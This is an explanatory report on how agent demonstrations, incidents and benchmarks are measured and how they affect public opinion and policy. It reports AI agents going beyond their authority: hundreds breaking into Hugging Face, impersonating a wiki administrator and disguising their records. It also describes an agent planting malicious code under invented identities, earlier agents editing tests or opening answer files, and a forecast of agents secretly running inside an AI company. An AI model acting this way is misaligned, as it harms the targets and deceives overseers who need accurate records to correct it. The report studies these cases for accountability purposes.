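OpenAI's researchers value agents highly despite the failure rates. In interviews they complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgement, according to The Rundown AI. Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Self-reports about AI have often been too generous, but this answer isn't absurd, because an agent that fails half the time can be very useful if its failures are easy to spot and it can try again while the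 researcher does something else. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, on average.

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, which means using them to break into or disrupt a system. But the review concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

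A model seven months ahead of the trend in April could do what the trend would have predicted for November. If hacking ability grew as fast as METR's latest horizons, that lead would be nearly two doublings, which justifies some alarm. But the lead is also short, and on 7 August OpenAI tightened security around its own Astra model after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, as defined in the company's safety framework.

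Exploiting software flaws is easier to measure than finding them. A tester can give every model the same known flaws and record which ones it exploits, so results from several generations of models form a trend. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in real software, so when an agent finds some, we can't tell what share of the total it found. The number it finds also rises with the amount of code it searches and the money spent on the search. To establish a practical gain, researchers would have to give an older model or a team of experts the same code and budget, then compare how many serious flaws each one found. A company's announcement of its best discoveries doesn't provide that comparison.

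Benchmarks and incidents can also give opposite impressions of the same agents. OpenAI's agents looked weaker on ExploitGym than they proved to be when they attacked Hugging Face, because many of the benchmark's tasks were probably impossible. The attack could make a single agent look stronger than it is, because hundreds of agents took part.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* shows how readily agents took unsanctioned actions, but not how difficult those actions were. It therefore neither supports nor undermines Epoch's conclusion about Mythos Preview.

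### The usual errors

| Kind of evidence | What it measures best | Usual direction of error | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral demonstration | Whether something is possible at all | Too high for typical performance | People share successes and leave out failed attempts and human help |
| Open-world evaluation | How an agent succeeds or fails at realistic work | Either way | One or two runs may be unusually good or bad |
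| Incident | What agents can do without anyone asking | Too high for ordinary use, too low for the total number of cases | Test conditions are often extreme, and many cases go unnoticed or unreported |
| Agent benchmark, including time horizons | Differences between models and progress over time | Too high for everyday work, too low for the ceiling | Tasks are clear and easy to score, but budgets and scaffolds may hold agents back |
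| Company data on internal work | Average performance on tasks people want done | Too low for what agents can do with guidance | Requests are vague, and success with human help may not count |
| Uplift study | How much AI helps people | Too low for current models in trials, too high in surveys | Trials are slow and the keenest users avoid them, while people tend to overestimate their own gains |

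The table shows the direction in which each kind of evidence tends to err, but a particular study can err the other way. For example, company data could overstate ability if the tasks with uncertain outcomes were mostly failures.

These errors make it less puzzling that a swarm of agents could solve the Navier–Stokes problem while the agents in CRUX #2 couldn't write an acceptable machine-learning paper. The swarm used a stronger model, but the tasks also differed in whether anyone could check the output, how useful the feedback was, and how much the agents could spend.

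Suppose 10,000 agents each have a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a correct result, so about ten of them do. If the results are proofs in Lean, software will accept those ten and reject the rest. If they are research papers, a reviewer who recognises every good paper but wrongly approves one bad paper in 100 will pass about 100 bad ones along with the ten good ones. Only about one in 11 of the approved papers will be good, and running more agents won't improve that proportion.

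Mathematics has the same problem when nobody has checked a proof by computer. On 6 October OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results, many with formal versions. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, The Rundown AI reported.

Feedback matters during the work as well as at the end. When a check fails in Lean, the agent learns which step of its argument is wrong. In CRUX #2, the mock reviewer's criticism didn't lead the agents to better experiments. Those agents also had only a few thousand dollars, while the swarm had several million. More money alone probably wouldn't have saved the papers, since the agents left much of their budget unspent, and a large budget is most useful to agents that can tell which of their ideas are worth funding.

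Some AI research provides good feedback. For example, a researcher can test a new training method by training a small model with it and measuring the result. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. Testing such ideas takes computing power, which OpenAI expects may become a more important limit on research as agents remove other bottlenecks.

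## How demonstrations and measurements affect public views of risk

Most people hear about agents only when something makes the news. The stories of 2026 could easily have made the public more afraid of AI, and older research on risk explains how that might happen. Surveys show a lot of worry, but there is little evidence that stories about agents caused it.

### Why some stories have more influence than others

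In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. Nineteen belonged to famous people of one sex, and 20 to less famous people of the other. When asked which sex had appeared more often, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the one with the famous names.

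A manager deciding whether to give a coding agent access to the company's data is in a similar position. The manager may remember the databases that agents deleted at Replit and PocketOS, but few people post about the sessions in which an agent left a database intact. The heuristic often works because common events tend to be easier to recall, but it fails when publicity determines which cases people hear about.

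Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) explains why an accident can alarm people far out of proportion to the damage. A train crash that kills many people may cause little lasting worry, because people feel they understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, but it did enormous harm to the nuclear industry because people took it as a sign that worse could follow, an effect Slovic called signal value.

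The agents' attack on Hugging Face has a high signal value for the same reason. The PocketOS deletion was serious, but people have been deleting the wrong files for decades, while hundreds of agents working together to break into a company was new. A strong reaction to a small accident is reasonable if the accident reveals a weakness that could lead to something worse, and much less reasonable if the conditions that caused it are unlikely to recur.

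*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson et al., 1988) describes how news of a risk can change as it spreads. The news passes through "stations", such as scientists, journalists, campaigners and friends, and each can strengthen or weaken the message by choosing what to repeat and how to interpret it. People's reactions can then have further effects, such as lost sales or new regulations.

Measurements spread in this way too. In February 2026, METR published its time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report, describes the reaction. A METR researcher told old college friends to expect a future that was "totally insane and chaotic", then posted the note on social media. A popular newsletter responded to the chart by asking when to start "kicking and screaming". Sky reported that the result had turned the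 technology world's mood from feverish to panicked.

Sky also qualified the message by noting that the chart is based on a 50% success rate and quoting METR's Joel Becker as saying that staff were "increasingly nervous" about their own measurements. But the report also mentioned that Becker had stopped paying into a pension, and readers will probably remember that better than how uncertain the measurements are.

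### How worried Americans are

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults in late September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", as did 54% of Republicans.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the same month that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, concludes from this that 73% believe there is such a risk.

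That is true only if even a tiny risk counts. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could still be very concerned about it. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken a few months earlier, in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction and only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A headline writer could therefore describe the public as terrified or indifferent, depending on which question they chose.

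Roser compared five surveys that recruited Americans at random. All five found more negative views than positive ones even though the questions differed, but the size of the gap depended on the answer options. When Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, 37% did, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned.

Opinion outside the United States is much more favourable. Gallup found that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Spectacular stories about agents spread easily between countries, so something more specific to the United States probably explains part of the pessimism there.

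### Before and after Moltbook and Hugging Face

Polls taken before and after Moltbook opened give little sign that it frightened the public. In a Fox News poll of registered voters that ended on 26 January, two days before the site opened, 60% thought the use of AI was moving too fast (*Majority of Voters Alarmed by Speed of AI Innovation*, 2026). About three weeks after the opening, the figure was 63% in a Pew Research Center survey of all adults (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The small difference could easily come from the question wording or the different groups surveyed.

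Comparing answers to the same question from the same pollster is a safer way to track opinion. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows almost no change over the year that included Moltbook, while Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less positive about AI. The closest such comparison for the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed in July, uses a question that Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September.

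| Pollster and answer | Before | After | Story in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) | Moltbook |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) | Moltbook |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Hugging Face |

Gallup's eight-point rise is the only large change, and Moltbook probably doesn't explain most of it. The shift was strongest among young adults, who had also become more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs. Pew's biggest increase came much earlier, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. ChaosGPT appeared in 2023, but ChatGPT also became widely known that year.

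Pew's February poll and AP-NORC's September poll also can't show whether the Hugging Face attack changed public opinion. The shares who said "too fast" were almost identical, at 63% and 64%, but 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, the share who said "too fast" was 75% in February and 65% in September. That difference doesn't show that the attack reassured people, because offering "not sure" may change who gives an opinion.

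Quinnipiac's stable result is better evidence, but the question was about daily life. An attack by agents on a technology company might make people more afraid of a catastrophe without changing what they expect from AI at work or at home. Other polls suggest that fear of catastrophe has grown. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

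Liberals and conservatives lived through the same incidents, so the incidents alone can't easily explain why only liberals became more worried. Kasperson and colleagues' idea of stations explains the difference better, since the two groups trust different politicians and news sources. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that President Trump had argued against slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. His argument may have reassured some of his supporters, though these polls can't show whether it did.

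Much else happened between the March and September polls. Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking ability, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. Data centres became an issue in the midterm campaigns. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses. The proof may have improved some people's views while the attack worsened others', which would leave the average unchanged.

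National polls can also miss a real effect if few people hear a story. Suppose a fifth of adults heard about the Hugging Face attack, and it persuaded one in ten of them that AI was developing too fast. The national figure would rise by two points. AP-NORC's margin of error is 2.9 points, and the margin for the difference between two such polls is about four points, so a two-point rise could not be distinguished from sampling error.

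Interviewing the same people again would give a more precise answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports on 1,241 people surveyed in February–March and again in June–July. However, the first round began after Moltbook opened, and the second ended two days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the survey cannot compare views before and after either event.

### Experiments on what changes people's minds

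An experiment could separate the effect of a story from that of other news by randomly assigning people to see an agent demonstration, an incident report, a benchmark chart or something unrelated, then comparing the groups' views of risk. No such experiment appears to have been published. The closest ones tested written warnings, headlines or a public talk.

In the most relevant study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues asked 815 Americans about AI before and after giving them several pages to read. Ninety-seven of them read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, this group viewed AI's effect on society less favourably. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times as probable if their views had changed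 as if they hadn't.

A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. The participants may also have guessed what answer the researchers expected, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. They became less confident in safety testing too, but the questions on that subject differed before and after, which may explain some of the shift. The results were inconclusive on whether humans could lose control of AI, the question closest to the Hugging Face attack.

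Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present-day harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. People remained much more worried about the immediate harms. This is good evidence that a frightening story doesn't reduce people's other worries about AI, at least in the short term.

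*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reported the largest change but had the weakest design. It surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk about the dangers of AI, and the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%. There was no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such a talk are not typical, as the starting figure of 50% suggests. Experts' views seem harder to change. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read articles on AI safety became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

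A vivid experience may also make a danger feel closer without changing what people think should be done. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI system to imagine how a long-term risk might affect them personally. The two experiments concerned satellites and science funding rather than AI. The exercise made the risks feel closer than reading an expert's description did, by a modest 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Its effect on attitudes was less dependable.

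Written warnings can change what people say about AI within an hour, but researchers have largely not tested whether viral demonstrations, incidents or METR's chart have made the public more afraid. It would also help if experiments asked participants what they now believe agents can do, because a rise in concern doesn't show whether a video left people better informed.

### Did the agents go "rogue"?

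Newspapers and researchers often describe the agents that attacked Hugging Face as rogue. Glyn Moody argues in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) that the word treats software as human and makes for good headlines but hides many important issues.

The attack gives some support to the objection to the word "rogue". The word suggests agents that abandoned their assignment, but most of these were trying to get a good score on it. It also draws attention away from OpenAI, because readers who picture a rebellious machine might never ask why the company turned off its usual filters or why it was slow to notice the breach.

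The word may not mislead readers, though. In most of their experiment, Hou and colleagues gave people neutral articles about AI, written in either human or mechanical terms. One version mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". On 12 of 13 measures, including how much people blamed developers for harm, the evidence favoured no difference between the two versions. The evidence on the other measure was inconclusive.

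This weakens the general case against such language more than the case against "rogue". The experiment didn't include that word, which is an accusation as well as a comparison with humans. A small effect could also build up over years of headlines.

Avoiding human terms altogether would hide important facts too. Techdirt itself reports that OpenAI agents impersonated the administrator of an old German-language wiki, using an account name that substituted a nearly identical Cyrillic letter. In a UK AI Security Institute test, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to get it approved. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Calling this a "malfunction" would leave out that the agent changed its approach to get past an obstacle. We can describe this behaviour as purposeful without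 deciding whether the agent has a mind.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot. Six months earlier, publicly known cases of cheating typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In the Hugging Face attack, over a thousand agents worked together, and some disguised what they had done. Cotra judged the attack to be more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover that would begin with agents taking control of an AI company.

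The fraction is hard to defend because there is no scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. Two cases are also too few to show that the next step will be as large, especially if companies respond to the attack. Cotra expected agents to be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company within six months, by around the end of February 2027. This prediction is about what agents could do, not whether they will try or whether a takeover will follow by then. Cotra added more explanation to the post after readers asked about it.

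The more modest claim that the attack was a serious warning is much better supported. The lack of filters helps to explain how the agents could attack, but not why hundreds of them cooperated without being told to, or why OpenAI took so long to notice. Those problems could recur in other settings, so the attack deserves much of the weight it has been given as a warning. Moody doesn't really disagree, and quotes Cotra's findings at length. One can take the warning seriously and still think "rogue" is a bad word for the attack.

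### Laughing and worrying at the wrong things

Funny failures can make agents seem safer than they are. Suppose people send a model 100 million easy requests a day and it gets only one in 100,000 wrong. It will still make about 1,000 silly mistakes a day, more than enough for new ones to appear regularly on social media. Someone who sees three of them learns almost nothing about how often the model fails, and even less about the hardest tasks it can do.

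ChaosGPT was harmless and easy to laugh at in 2023, but anyone who concluded then that agents in general couldn't do serious harm was wrong a little over three years later. The shop agent that ordered live fish could mislead people in a similar way, because an agent's poor business sense doesn't show how well it can find flaws in software.

Frightening stories can lead people to worry about the wrong thing. Coast FM linked to a Sky News story about Moltbook with the headline "'Humanity is cooked': AIs now have their own social network". Much of the alarm was about secret languages and a robot religion, while the site's database was exposing users' email addresses and access keys. Users could do little about the religion, but they could have replaced their keys the same day they heard about the exposure.

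The Hugging Face attack could similarly mislead people into thinking that the chatbot on their phone is about to attack someone. In OpenAI's later tests, ChatGPT's usual set-up made such attacks far rarer. The more urgent danger came from how the company tested powerful agents, and customers can't avoid that danger by giving up the chatbot.

There is some evidence that the public isn't mainly worried about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September, after a summer of stories about rogue agents, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. Without earlier results for the same question, it is unclear whether those stories narrowed the gap.

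## How policymakers use incidents, demonstrations and benchmarks

Official reports and letters often cite their evidence, so the influence of a story about agents is easier to trace in them than in polls, which can't easily show whether it changed anyone's mind. In 2026 the White House cited METR's chart as a sign of progress, and members of Congress cited the Hugging Face attack when they demanded information from OpenAI.

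### METR's chart in two official reports

Over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. One of its headline findings is that coding agents "can now reliably complete" some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. "Reliably" here means 80% of the time. If failures were random, an agent with that success rate would complete five such tasks in a row only about a third of the time. The report later acknowledges that 80% is probably too low for many workplaces to let an agent work alone, and that METR's tasks leave out the incomplete information and coordination of real projects.

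The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, instead reproduces METR's chart at a 50% success rate, with a scale that runs to six hours. Both reports rely on METR, but an official who read only one could think that agents can handle half-hour tasks or tasks several times as long, depending on which one they read.

The White House economists concluded from the trend that AI is becoming "able to manage larger and larger projects on its own". METR's results don't support that, because its tasks were self-contained and came with clear instructions. The 50% success rate and the restriction to software engineering appear in the chart's title but not in the text about the trend.

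In other respects the chapter was too cautious. It gave the doubling time as seven months, but METR's newer estimate for models released since 2023 was 131 days. The chapter also cited METR's work from 2025 in describing agents as "currently unable to carry out substantive projects by themselves". That is hard to reconcile with the C compiler that a team of agents had built by February, even though the compiler had faults.

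The economists used the chart, along with figures on investment and revenue, to show how fast AI is advancing. They then described the administration's policies for building data centres and cutting regulation. Campaigners who want to slow AI down use the same chart. Both sides can accept it because it measures only what agents can do, not whether that is good for anyone.

METR also advises governments directly. In a 2025 comment on the US government's AI Action Plan, METR recommended planning for AI systems that work independently "over long time horizons". It belongs to a consortium set up by the US standards agency NIST and to California's cybersecurity task force. It also gives technical help to the European AI Office. Officials may therefore rely on METR's results without citing them.

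Political statements are even harder to trace to specific evidence. In a foreword to the international report, the UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the pace of progress demands "an up-to-date, shared understanding of AI capabilities", but named no measurement or incident.

### Who cited the Hugging Face attack

Many official actions came after the attack, but only some cited it. The table draws on the congressional letters and two news reports, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) and *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

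| Date in 2026 | Official action | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee ask OpenAI for a briefing | The attack |
| 10 August | 29 House Democrats ask OpenAI for its logs and call for hearings | The attack and other test incidents |
| 9 September | Senator Richard Blumenthal questions OpenAI and calls for mandatory audits | The attack and later findings about it |
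| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens a subcommittee investigation | OpenAI's own report on the attack |
| 28 September | Florida's attorney general asks a court for an injunction against OpenAI | News reporting on possible incidents at several companies |
| 29 September | AI companies sign a pledge at the White House to police themselves | No reported link to the attack |
| Early October | A federal task force tells AI companies to report incidents immediately | A separate case involving Anthropic |
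| 14 October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic | Unknown, but the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack |

The FTC's investigation was already under way when OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July, according to Walker. The attack therefore can't have started it, though it may have influenced what the agency later asked for. This case is the easiest to misread because CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and said the investigation had begun "this summer", which sounds like a response to the attack.

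Curi reports that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long. The FTC wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It has authority over unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so it might ask whether a company advertised its agents as safe while its own records suggested otherwise. The attack originated in an internal test, so it bears on that question only indirectly. The FTC could also finish its work without learning how often agents misbehave.

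The Florida case shows how an unverified count can enter official proceedings. On 26 September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of possible incidents. Two days later, Florida's attorney general cited that reporting in court. Nobody had yet established how many of the possible incidents were real or how many agent runs they came from.

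### What members of Congress asked for

The first letter came from a Republican, Andy Ogles, and a Democrat, Delia Ramirez. In the version that House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, they worried that OpenAI had failed to detect the attack as it happened. They also raised the problem that safeguards on AI models can stop defenders from using those models to investigate a break-in. Stricter safeguards could therefore make such attacks harder to investigate.

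House Democrats relied on early accounts in their letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) and got important details wrong. They blamed "an AI agent", when about 700 took part. They also assumed that the agents were after the test answers, but the outside reviewers later found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Still, the letter mostly asked for logs and a timeline, which were reasonable requests regardless of how many agents took part or what they were trying to do.

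Several of its 23 questions were about frequency. The members asked how often the models had reached the open internet without permission, how many times in the past year OpenAI's internal agents had exceeded their authority, and how many of those cases the company had disclosed. These questions would cover incidents that did no harm, which rarely become public. However, the members never asked for the total number of runs, so even complete answers would not have let them calculate how often incidents occurred per run.

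The evidence the members cited has the same gap. Six days after the UK AI Security Institute disclosed two unsanctioned actions by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the members included them in their letter without giving the number of test runs.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, mostly by pointing to material it or others had already published. In a follow-up letter, Greg Casar, who led the original one, called the response "insufficient" because the company had still not released the logs.

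Blumenthal (2026) focused on what the outside reviewers could not examine. OpenAI had given them data from a single week, and other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an abandoned German website. Blumenthal argued that this showed the need for mandatory independent audits, which his bill would require. The evidence fits the proposal well, because the limits of a voluntary review are a good reason to give auditors a legal right of access, even if such attacks turn out to be rare. The reviewers were more positive about the arrangement, and METR told Forlini that OpenAI's cooperation "sets an excellent precedent".

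Hawley, a Republican, combined the attack with much more speculative evidence. The letter, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), mentions three Anthropic researchers who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The attack can't show whether that estimate is right. Hawley also called OpenAI "reckless" for not doing more once its researchers knew about the agents' behaviour. In its report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but according to Forlini it also said that it learned of the breach itself only about a week later.

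### Demonstrations and hearings

Demonstrations can also enter the official record. For one hearing in the 2025–2026 Congress, a member of the U.S. House of Representatives submitted *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, a report by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The title is a claim about what models can do, which is narrower than a claim about what they tend to do. The report's inclusion is weak evidence of influence, since the hearing record also lists a news story about foreign prisons.

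An attack can lead more directly to a hearing. Briefly's *Anthropic CEO called to testify before Congress about Chinese AI cyberattack* reported that the chair of the House Homeland Security Committee had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify. A foreign adversary had used a commercial AI system for nearly an entire cyber operation. Because people chose to carry out that attack, the case is evidence about misuse. Rules against misuse, such as checks on who can use a model, would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative.

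### How law turns incidents into data

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, and an Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028.

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, mainly covers deaths and injuries, harm from catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The deletion of PocketOS's database would not qualify. The Hugging Face attack might, because some agents disguised their records, but OpenAI would have had to judge how much the deception added to the risk of catastrophe.

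Reporting deadlines also can't help until a company notices an incident. The delay came before anyone at OpenAI had noticed the breach. The company found evidence of its agents' role on 20 July and announced it the next day, sooner than either state's deadline would have required.

Once reports arrive, regulators will have counts, which they could easily mistake for rates. Anthropic found six cases of unauthorised access and the UK AI Security Institute found ten runs with unsanctioned actions, but Anthropic had searched over a thousand times as many runs. A regulator who saw only the counts might think the two sets of tests had similar problems.

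Trends will be just as hard to interpret. If a company doubled its use of agents in a year and went from catching a quarter of incidents to catching half, its reports would quadruple even if its agents were no more likely to misbehave, while a careless company's reports might stay flat. California plans to publish its data in anonymous, combined form, so outsiders won't be able to adjust for each company's usage.

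Audits could do better if auditors can choose which records to examine. They could estimate the incident rate from a random sample of runs, but the sample would have to be very large because incidents are rare. At Anthropic's average of one case in 23,500 runs, an auditor would have to check about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. That is too many for a team to read, so auditors would probably need to have AI models do most of the reading, as the reviewers of the Hugging Face attack did. They could find more cases by concentrating on the riskiest tests, since four of Anthropic's six cases came from one test, but they would then learn less about the overall rate.

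### Evidence that comes too early or too late

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls policymakers' central difficulty an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The report shows how quickly good evidence can become outdated. It relied on work published before December 2025 and came out two months later. According to its summary of expert opinion, AI could not carry out multi-day projects independently or solve mathematical problems that required novel insight. Within about seven months, OpenAI's agents had produced the Navier–Stokes proof. The report also cited METR's finding that AI slowed experienced programmers by 19%, but that same month METR published newer results that suggested a speedup.

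The report's leaders knew that annual publication was too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article about an earlier update, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they had started publishing between annual editions. More frequent reports can shorten the delay before officials see a result, but they can't speed up the research itself. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory took a whole summer, and much stronger models had appeared by the time anyone could use its findings.

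Early evidence can draw policymakers' attention to the wrong problem. For example, a legislator who drafted a bill in Moltbook's first week might have tried to ban secret languages between agents and overlooked the exposed access keys.

After the Hugging Face attack, Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, urged Congress to investigate immediately and to consider stronger legal safeguards and independent oversight. It argued that experts had been presenting evidence of the risks for years while Congress moved slowly. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", according to TechSpot. One well-documented attack is enough to show that agents can break into a company. Estimating how often they succeed would mean waiting for more attacks, and the next target could be a hospital. But one attack under unusual test conditions can't show which safeguards would work best elsewhere.

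FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is much more suspicious of alarm. Walker reports that Ferguson thinks AI companies are trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would act as a "moat" against smaller competitors. Companies may well have that motive, but the attack was still real, as Hugging Face's own published forensic evidence shows. Ferguson is nonetheless running the FTC's investigation, and Curi reports that he has echoed the view that companies shouldn't release unsafe systems.

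The White House economists come closer to arguing for systematic measurement. Before the attack, they wrote that AI's effects on growth and jobs were uncertain and needed constant monitoring, and they warned that excessive regulation raises costs, especially for small businesses. But the administration was already removing regulations without waiting for the results of that monitoring, so it was also acting on incomplete evidence.

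How much evidence officials need depends on what they plan to do with it. A request for logs does little harm if the alarm proves false, and it produces better evidence either way. Most official actions that cited the Hugging Face attack were requests of this kind, and officials only needed to know that something serious had happened to make them. Requiring companies to isolate powerful agents during tests is a bigger step, but the attack supports it fairly directly because it showed what agents can do when isolation fails. To restrict the agents that ordinary customers use, officials would need evidence about how those agents behave in ordinary use. The attack doesn't provide that evidence, and the new reporting laws may not either.

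## How to report what an agent can do

The two official reports that relied on METR gave very different impressions of agents, largely because one used an 80% success rate and the other used 50%. Readers could have reconciled them at once if each report had printed the success rate and the kind of task beside its figure. But writers can report these conditions only if the testers publish them, and testers often don't.

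*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a prompting setting. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Where more than one had, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the comparisons. Some of the missing details may exist in documents that the underlying databases don't cover.

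Reuel and colleagues also observe that evaluators have rarely adopted long documentation forms, which take effort and duplicate other paperwork. A workable form therefore has to be short, and ten entries cover most of what a reader needs:

| Entry | What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Exact version, who supplied it, and when the runs took place | A newer version may do much better |
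| Scaffold | Tools, memory, standing instructions and safety filters | The same model can score very differently in another scaffold |
| Budget | Limits on money and time, and how much the agent used | More spending can turn a failure into a success |
| Task | The instructions, the setting and what counted as finished | An easier version of a task can have the same name |
| Attempts | Every run, including failures, rehearsals and abandoned runs | A success means little without its denominator |
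| Human help | Each intervention, with the reason for it | Help can decide the outcome |
| Judging | Who or what checked the result, and how | An agent can pass a check without doing the job |
| Quantity claimed | Ceiling, average or reliability | The three can be far apart for the same agent |
| Limits | The most tempting conclusion that the result doesn't support | Many readers will otherwise draw it |
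| Expiry | The event that should prompt a new test | Results for old models circulate for years |

### Filling in the form

A product name doesn't fully identify what somebody tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that two companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to save computing power. The scaffold also affects the result, and Pilditch and colleagues point out that its effect is hard to separate from the model's. It is therefore safer to credit a result to the model and scaffold together, such as Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, than to the model alone.

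The budget entry should give both the limit and the amount the agent used. An agent that runs out of money halfway through a job might have finished it with more, whereas the CRUX #2 agents failed with more than half of their model credits left. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest measuring partial progress to see whether extra spending brings the agent closer to its goal.

Under attempts, evaluators should also list the prompts and settings they tried and discarded. If testers try 50 prompts on the same 20 tasks and report the best score, part of that score is luck. Even if every prompt had a true success rate of 50%, the best of the 50 would typically score about 75%. The International Network calls this kind of error one of the most common and consequential in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends adjusting prompts on 70% to 80% of the tasks and reporting a score only on the rest,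 which testers shouldn't look at beforehand.

Evaluators should decide before the run which kinds of human help they will allow. Clearing a CAPTCHA for the agent is usually harmless, but suggesting a better strategy supplies part of the skill under test. A run with that kind of help is evidence of what a person and an agent can do together.

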